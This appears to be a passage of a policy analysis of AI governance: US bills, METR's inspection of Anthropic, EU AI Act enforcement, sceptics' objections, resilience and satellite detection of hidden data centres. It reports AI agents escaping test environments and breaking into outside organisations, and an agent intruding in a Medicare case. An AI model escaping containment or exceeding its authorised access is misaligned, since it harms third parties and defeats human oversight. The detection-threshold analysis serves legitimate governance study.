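| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July | The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Developers would have to be able to shut their systems down |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Permanent ban on developing superintelligence |
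| Amodei's plan | Published outline, not a bill | The government could block training |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to giving Washington the powers it lacks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could seek civil or criminal penalties against a company that refused, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The strictest duties would fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. amuse's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* explains that those companies would have to hire assessors licensed by the Commerce Department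 to judge whether their safety frameworks were good enough, including for models used only internally.

On 30 November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on AI (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, Axios). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, made the most detailed proposal. He wants companies to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, and to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Under his proposal, the government could block models that failed independent tests, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more capable one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports these proposals and his view that a full pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable".

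The plan goes beyond a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress earlier in the autumn. Under that draft, the Commerce Department would have had to go to federal court to block a model, according to a company statement that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep out competitors. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but the many firms that make small custom models cannot. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of the Axios column, contrasts this with safety advocates' warning that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

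A size threshold like the one in the FRONTIER Act would answer much of the objection about cost. But it would leave small developers, including those who publish open-weight models, almost unsupervised. A law could hardly satisfy both Sacks and the safety advocates, and which of them it should favor depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs.

Sacks had also objected in September that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without anyone's permission if they thought their unreleased models were too dangerous. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But a company that slows down alone may lose ground to one that does not, and Amodei argues that only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

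Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think Amodei's plan is too weak. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid companies to develop or deploy systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate people. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in November that the bill would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill goes further than the other American measures, but it would bind only those within American jurisdiction. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to close that gap.

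None of the federal bills has become law. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

### What outside inspectors saw at Anthropic

A law that lets officials stop dangerous AI development is of little use unless they can detect it. The best evidence on how much an outsider can learn comes from METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

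METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

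Counting the company's chips would not have revealed this acceleration, just as it would not have revealed the Medicare breach. A government that examined only models about to be released would also have missed much of it. The systems behind the acceleration were internal, and three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

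Published company documents would not have filled the gap. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

METR's own report has a similar problem. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from it, and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is serious, because publishing the causes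 of the acceleration could help laboratories that no American regulator can reach. A confidential report to a government would avoid that danger, but readers of the public version have to trust METR.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Sacks said in September that METR was too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. Government inspectors would be less open to that criticism, but they would need the same rare skills.

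The larger weakness is that METR was there by invitation. In October Anthropic also gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This arrangement shows that close inspection of a frontier developer is feasible. But the November assessment covered only Anthropic, and a company with more to hide could decline such a visit.

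Two bills before Congress would make some of this voluntary cooperation mandatory. Fist and colleagues explain that the FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from the internal use of models, and notice of critical incidents within 72 hours. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, developers would have to report any internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate AI research. Officials could then learn of an acceleration like Anthropic's without waiting for the developer to invite them in. They would still know far less about a laboratory in China than METR learned about Anthropic in eleven weeks.

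## The case for European law as the world's rule

The European Union already has a binding law on frontier models, the AI Act of 2024, and an AI Office within the European Commission to enforce it. Supporters think the Act could become the world's rule without a treaty or a chip embargo, because companies everywhere want to sell to Europeans. American control of AI, by contrast, would depend on bills that Congress has not passed and on a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead.

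The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this mechanism the Brussels effect. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* describes two forms of it. In the de facto effect, companies follow EU rules worldwide. Many websites, for example, ask all visitors for consent to cookies, as EU privacy law demands, because one procedure is simpler than two. In the de jure effect, multinational companies that have adapted to the EU's rules then oppose conflicting rules elsewhere, and other countries pass similar laws. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, quotes Bradford's 2023 prediction that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect".

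### Bradford's five conditions

Under Bradford's theory, an EU law spreads this way only when the EU has a large market, a capable regulator and strict standards, the law's targets cannot move away, and firms will not make different versions of their products for different regions.

The EU has about 450 million consumers. Training a frontier model costs the same however many countries buy it, so a developer that stopped selling in Europe would lose revenue and save little. Moving its headquarters would not help either, since "a US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," as the lawyer Elisabetta Righini put it in The Next Web. The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, and European customers stay where they are even if investors shift capital to a country with lighter rules.

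The best argument for a Brussels effect on frontier AI is that the product is hard to split by region. Brookings contrasts LinkedIn, whose algorithms draw on one worldwide network, with hiring software that a developer builds separately for each region. LinkedIn would find it hard to follow EU rules only in Europe, while the hiring software's developer could do so easily. That analysis dates from 2022, before lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models, but a frontier model is much more like LinkedIn. It has one set of weights, which a developer cannot protect from theft in Europe alone. The developer also needs to test the model for dangerous abilities only once, because the results hold in every country.

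Developers can limit who has access to a model much more easily than they can build separate versions of it. In spring 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos, a model that had set off a debate about AI and cybersecurity, only to selected partners. A developer that disliked the EU's rules could likewise launch elsewhere first or never launch in Europe.

The EU's capacity to enforce its rules is less certain. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission itself can fine the developers of general-purpose models. This is an advantage over the EU's privacy law, which 27 national authorities enforce, some of them poorly. But Christoph describes the unit overseeing the most capable models as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff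 for this work by 2030.

Strictness matters because a company that satisfies the most demanding regulator can usually sell everywhere. The EU AI Act's extra duties for powerful models start at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and its fines are far higher. But the US government was stricter about releases in the summer of 2026. OpenAI waited for its approval before launching GPT-5.6 broadly, a step the AI Act does not require.

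Crum doubts that AI fits the theory. Earlier EU digital laws dealt with familiar harms such as breaches of privacy, while the risks of AI are so uncertain that the Act mostly prescribes procedures. Crum therefore expects regulators around the world to learn from one another instead of copying the EU. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expect the Act to spread, but worry that it would also spread the model it follows, EU product-safety law, which they consider a poor way to protect fundamental rights.

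Although their concern is not catastrophic risk, both criticisms apply to it. If every country adopted the AI Act, developers everywhere would have to assess and reduce the risks of their models. But the rules would not limit how powerful a model could be, and they would still centre on products that companies bring to market.

### What the Act requires of frontier developers

The Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines place a model in the lower tier if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The developer of such a model must document it, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

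Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses a systemic risk. GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have crossed this line. The developer of such a model must also:

- notify the Commission within two weeks
- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development
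- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattacks.

The threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model that nobody reported, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text, which defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The agent in the Medicare case read some program files and left a test file behind. A similar intrusion in Europe might not meet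 this definition, although it would be the kind of warning a regulator needs.

In 2025, independent experts drew up a code of practice that turns these general duties into specific commitments. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act until the EU has formal technical standards, and those that do not sign must prove compliance some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. Meta has not, and according to Christoph it can expect more requests for information as a result.

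### What the AI Office can do, and has done

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice". If talks are not enough, the Commission can demand documents. It can then test the model itself or appoint experts to test it, with access to the source code if necessary. Finally, it can order the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

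Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. A developer cannot protect itself by staying silent, because refusing to answer a request or blocking a test is a separate offence.

None of these powers expressly allows the Commission to stop a training run. The closest is the power to order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission has not yet tried to use for that purpose.

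Just before the powers took effect, the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The duties of frontier developers stayed in place. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office also became the only supervisor of AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model. This gives the Office a fuller view of the big developers but adds work for its small staff.

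Until August the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that by May the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access, although Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. In June, Anthropic agreed to share it with the Commission.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies for missing summaries of their training data and details of how they complied with copyright law. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to the news site Arab48.

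In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

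On 6 November the Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

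The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It had not yet penalised either company.

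This pace is normal for the European Commission. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened its first proceedings within months and imposed no fines in the first year. But between OpenAI's disclosure and the replies of 24 November, a developer with 100,000 H100s could have completed about four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The Office's powers are much better suited to a company that expects to sell in Europe for years and wants to stay on good terms with its regulator than to an emergency.

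### A model trained outside Europe

Suppose a company in Singapore trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s and plans to sell it in Europe. The run takes 29 days and crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about three. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or knowing that it will, whichever comes first. Anyone who reserves 100,000 chips for a month knows roughly how much computing they will do, so the two weeks should start before the run does. The AI Office similarly expects notice once developers know they are building one of the most advanced models. Even if the two weeks started at the crossing, the deadline would fall on day 17, with 12 days of training left.

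If the company obeys, the Office learns of the run early enough to ask questions before it ends. If the company doesn't report the run, the Office has no satellites or inspectors in Singapore to detect it. An employee might report it through the Office's anonymous channel for insiders, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes. Otherwise the Office would probably learn of the model when the company launched it.

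Now suppose that the company never offers the model in the EU. The Act defines placing a model on the market as making it available on the Union market for the first time, and its duties fall on companies that do this. The Singaporean company would have no duty to notify anyone, and the Office would have no legal basis for testing the model or ordering changes to it. How the Act applies depends on what the company does next:

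| What the company does with the model | Do the Act's duties for frontier models apply? | What the AI Office can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access to customers in the EU | Yes | Demand information, test, order withdrawal, fine |
| Publishes the weights, also for Europeans | Yes, if this is part of a commercial activity | The same, but it cannot retrieve the copies |
| Uses the model only inside the company | Disputed | Ask questions and risk a legal challenge |
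| Sells access only outside the EU | No | Rely on public information and other governments |

It is unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) refers to a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, under which the duties do not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's next commercial model could arguably be either exempt or covered. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal use, along with arguments against them. The answer matters a great deal because the models behind the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic were internal.

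### What the Act leaves out

Defenders of the Act can reply that the Singaporean company is a rare case. The leading American developers sell in Europe, and most have signed the code. If a company kept one model out of the EU, the Act would still apply to the others it sold there. This is a good reply for commercial developers, but it does not cover a government laboratory with nothing to sell, or a company that uses a powerful model privately for a year before offering it to anyone.

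Government laboratories may fall outside the Act for another reason. It does not apply to AI systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* gives the legal grounds, which include the EU treaty's protection of national security as a matter for member states. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers a system that also has civilian uses, but it exempts purely military projects even inside the EU. Governments that copied the Act could hardly object to similar exemptions for their own armed forces.

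The Act's exclusion for research has caused the most trouble so far. It exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. Lawyers cited by Constantin say this puts testing out of the AI Office's reach, including the tests from which the OpenAI and Anthropic agents escaped. The July amendments left the exclusion in place, and by September lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the Act needed an update, according to MLex (2026).

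The Act's exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but an accidental escape is a poor fit for that exception, even if the agent breaks into a real company. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, and neither developer intended its agents to attack strangers.

The Commission's better argument rests on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from development. On this view, a developer that already sells frontier models in Europe fails in that duty if its testing allows agents to get into other people's computers. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Virkkunen also maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If this reading prevails, the Commission could question American developers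 about experiments in California, which would greatly extend European power. A developer would probably answer that the duty applies to each model only once it is on the market, and so doesn't cover a model still in testing.

Enforcing that reading would also have political consequences. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion under another law in July, Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. The two companies the Commission was planning to investigate formally are also American. Europe has one means of pressure that does not depend on its consumers, which is the Dutch company ASML's monopoly on the machines that print the finest circuits. But the AI Act gives the Commission no power over that monopoly.

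## The case that no authority could do it

Supporters of a treaty, of American control and of the AI Act hope to close the gaps in their schemes with more inspectors, new laws or more members. Sceptics think no such reform would be enough. They make three claims, often together: outsiders cannot see dangerous development, states will not agree to limit it, and an authority strong enough to stop it should not exist. Different evidence bears on each claim. Better satellite pictures, for example, might refute the first but would not answer the third.

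### "Development cannot be seen"

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the American think tank R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) argues that software is harder to track than a drone or a missile because code is only information. Data and computing power have many legal uses, so owning them does not prove that someone is building dangerous AI. Even physical materials can disappear. In early 2023, the IAEA reported that about 2.5 tons of natural uranium had gone missing from a site in Libya.

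Thierer also relies on a 2016 article for the claim that people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware. That is true of much research, but not of frontier training, which now uses sites that draw hundreds of megawatts.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), because it holds even if today's largest data centres are easy to find. They oppose non-proliferation policies, such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models, which limit how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. Many organisations already publish their complete code, data and training methods. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of using that knowledge, so more and more places could train a given model, until monitoring data centres becomes impractical.

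This argument works only if dangerous models will soon need so little compute that training them looks like ordinary computing. If they keep needing tens of thousands of chips, published methods will be of little use to anyone without the hardware. As long as large training runs remain necessary, the few companies that make advanced chips, memory and lithography machines are a physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan write in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that AI has no such bottleneck.

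The later essay adds that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months at most. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) also describes tests in which several open-weight models were "quite comparable" to frontier models, and their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. This is good evidence against restricting only a few American companies, but weaker evidence against a worldwide limit, because the gap arose while developers almost everywhere were free to train and publish models.

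### "States will not agree"

Thierer's political argument would hold even if detection were perfect. A government that stops developing AI while its rivals continue may avoid one danger but face another, such as military defeat. In 2021 an American national security commission called defending against AI-equipped adversaries without AI "an invitation to disaster".

Plenty of historical evidence supports Thierer. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to sign the 1997 treaty banning land mines. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly developed biological weapons on a massive scale. In 2023 over 60 countries, including the United States and China, called for responsible military AI, but they also warned that adopting AI too slowly could bring "a military disadvantage".

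This argument assumes that governments will continue to fear a rival's lead more than the technology itself, even if they can check what the rival is doing. The Soviet example only weakly supports this, because the convention had no inspectors. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their rivalry, formed a tacit partnership because they expected many more countries to build the bomb. That partnership led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But the treaty let both keep their arsenals, so it is a better precedent for the United States and China jointly restricting other countries than for the two restricting themselves. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires both.

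Some analysts expect partial agreement instead. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a patchwork of overlapping institutions, none with authority over the others. Thierer favours constant dialogue and informal norms over binding global rules. A patchwork could spread knowledge and common standards even while the great powers quarrel. It would be much worse at halting a training run, because countries could choose whichever body suited them.

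### "Such an authority should not exist"

The third claim is moral and political, and it would matter most if the first two were wrong. Its premise is that preventing dangerous AI would take broad powers and no institutional design could keep those powers from being abused.

Thierer argues mainly against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has suggested that some future invention might make mass destruction so easy that only pervasive surveillance and strong global governance could prevent it. Thierer thinks officials could not watch only the dangerous work, because the same science underlies helpful and harmful AI. They would have to monitor researchers continuously. Such a system might still miss the danger, yet it would give governments great control over what people say and where they go.

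*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (Tabarrok, 2022) similarly calls global totalitarianism an existential risk in its own right, a danger Bostrom also discusses. In the comments on the essay, Tabarrok accepted that Bostrom presents the benefits of surveillance as one consideration and does not conclude that the world should adopt it.

Abuse could also develop gradually in a democracy. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a government serious about non-proliferation to restrict open-weight models first, then access to capable closed models, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers between countries. They would demand a stronger justification for a measure the more of these features it has:

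- It restricts an activity because of harm that officials expect, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- Its burden falls on people who make a tool and not on those who misuse it.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 arguably had all three. A ratified AI treaty would avoid the third.

Opponents of a world authority cite American rules on encryption as their main historical warning. The federal government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory "backdoors" that would let officials read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and later governments undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. A world authority might have no court above it to make a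 similar correction.

A second danger is concentrated power. When only a few companies may build advanced models, many products depend on the same ones, and a single flaw can affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' employees would have the access needed for much safety research, and a single theft of model weights could undo the whole policy. The political danger is greater still, because an authority that could halt everyone else's training while continuing its own would soon control the most capable AI in the world.

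Research would suffer as well. Thierer points out that a robotic suit built to strengthen soldiers could also help a paralysed person walk. Scientists who expect inspections may fear losing trade secrets and choose another subject. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, worries in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that fear of AI systems improving AI could lead to policies that ban progress in fields such as biomedicine.

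### A narrow authority with several keys

Ball nevertheless supports worldwide rules to keep people in practical control of AI development. This suggests that one could answer the third claim by giving the authority a narrow task. If it supervised only the largest computing sites, it would deal with a few companies and have no reason to read private messages or follow individual scientists. Belfield's threshold, which only a few companies would cross each year, comes close to this. The draft treaty goes far beyond it, since it would register any cluster larger than 16 H100s and have governments keep track of thousands of researchers.

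The difficulty is keeping the authority's task narrow. If algorithms keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, a model that now takes 100,000 H100s running for a month to train would take about 1,235 running for a month four years from now. To keep stopping such models, the authority would have to supervise sites about eighty times smaller, and far more of them. The fear that its powers would keep expanding therefore rests partly on the same premise as the claim that development cannot be detected, which is that dangerous models will need less and less hardware. The authority can stay small if those models keep needing enormous sites.

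Another reply is to require several parties to approve any enforcement. A commenter on *Falling AI Costs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this with how nuclear weapons are controlled. A government could in theory use them to hold its own citizens hostage, but only if many people in the chain of command cooperated. The commenter would spread authority over a powerful AI project in the same way.

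Each additional veto makes both abuse and legitimate enforcement harder, as with the American and Chinese vetoes in the draft treaty. Voting also takes time, and within hours a large site could finish a run that the draft forbids. One compromise would let inspectors pause a run immediately but require several governments to approve a longer halt. The draft's thirty-day emergency limits already work similarly. Such a rule would protect governments with vetoes more than everyone else, so smaller countries would need their own votes or a court they could appeal to.

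These safeguards address much of the objection to a narrow authority, but not the objection to one that polices research. Leaving AI uncontrolled could also concentrate power, since the first company or state to build a superintelligence might dominate the rest.

### Making society harder to harm

Most sceptics accept that AI can do serious damage. Many would prepare society for that damage by building resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Resilience includes making a shock, such as the theft of a model's weights, less likely to cause harm and limiting the damage if it does.

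In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions by two questions: how far AI could transform society, and how much people and institutions will slow that transformation. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics take only the first seriously, while defenders of the status quo take only the second seriously. The "missing quadrant" is the position of people who take both seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when attackers have such models. They call resilience "the most neglected component today", though they accept that slowing technological change can provide valuable time.

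In cybersecurity, this would mean paying people to report software flaws and using AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids before attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and that defenders benefited because the tools were public. Defenders can benefit from open-weight models for the same reason. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked the work, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

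Governments and companies could defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and detecting outbreaks sooner. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* adds protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medical countermeasures. The foundation has committed $25 billion to resilience, according to ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* The article also found that more than 50 experts could not agree on what the term covers.

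The United States can build resilience without a treaty with China, but only if its own government is competent. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government has a poor record on all of these. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warned in December that American operators of critical infrastructure were adopting AI faster than anyone could protect against the risks.

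### Where critics think resilience falls short

The case for resilience is strongest for harms a society can recover from, such as a cyberattack on a hospital or an intrusion like the Medicare breach. Biological attacks are a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against existing bioterrorism will also work against attackers who use AI, but those defences protect less well if AI enables more people to try. Suppose they stop 99 of every 100 attempts. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 10 per cent with ten independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 63 per cent with a hundred.

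This is a reason both to restrict dangerous abilities and to prepare for attacks. RAND's strategy against a pandemic-scale attack combines stronger safeguards on models with DNA screening, early detection and rapid response. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, expects a large attack to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), he said developers already have good tools for making closed models very secure against misuse. With closed models, a decision by a developer or regulator could therefore prevent harm that hospitals and police would otherwise have to manage.

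The sharpest disagreement is over loss of control. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence that escaped human control could leave nobody able to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this risk speculative, by which they mean that further research might show it to be zero. They expect organisations to test an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and to shut down or redesign one that misbehaves. The incidents of 2026 weaken that argument, because some of the agents that broke into outside systems did so while being tested. However, the damage was limited, and none of those agents was a superintelligence.

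Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that some measures they favour, including releasing open-weight models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course, though governments could not recall models that people had already downloaded.

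## Can hidden data centres be found?

The most testable of the sceptics' three claims is that outsiders cannot see dangerous AI development. No government has yet searched for an undeclared data centre under an AI treaty, so most of the evidence comes from researchers looking for data centres that nobody was hiding.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of AI hardware into three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that their owners have not declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to break the rules.

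Their reasoning depends on what an authority could do if its normal methods failed. Inspectors who could not tell what the chips in a monitored building were doing could cut the power. If new chips were going missing, governments could halt production at the few factories that make them. Both measures are drastic, and their cost rises as more owners fall under the rules, but they work as well for a hundred chips as for a hundred thousand. An authority has no such last resort against a building it does not know about. Smaller buildings are also harder to find, because fewer people work in them and they look more like their neighbours.

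If simpler chips became good enough for dangerous models, secret chip factories could also become feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten worry less about secret factories, because a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

Tracking new chips would make the search easier, because if none could reach hidden sites, inspectors would only have to find chips hidden before the agreement began. Treaty designers have given the search less thought than the other two problems. Across eight proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten count fifteen kinds of measure for keeping monitored chips within the rules and only eight for finding hidden chips.

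### What satellite images show

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) agrees with Sastry and colleagues that large-scale AI hardware can be detected. This is true of the largest sites. Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will cover an area almost the size of Manhattan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. But a building for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch.

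According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers look for cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The search usually starts with a tip. After a newspaper reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, the researchers searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, found likely buildings and matched them to a known Amazon site in Indiana. Without the tip, they would have had to search far more than one county.

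Cooling is the most useful of the three features, but it becomes less distinctive as sites shrink. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of cooling equipment with the time each site would need for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak rate.

| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
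|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 290 days |

The cooling equipment of a 10 MW data centre looks out of place. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is unusual. At 1 MW, an analyst would see the same chillers as on a hotel. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container.

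The last column matters for choosing a threshold. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but a site with 1,000 H100s, too small to stand out from space, could reach that in a month. The same site would need almost eight years to reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so that threshold better matches what satellites can show.

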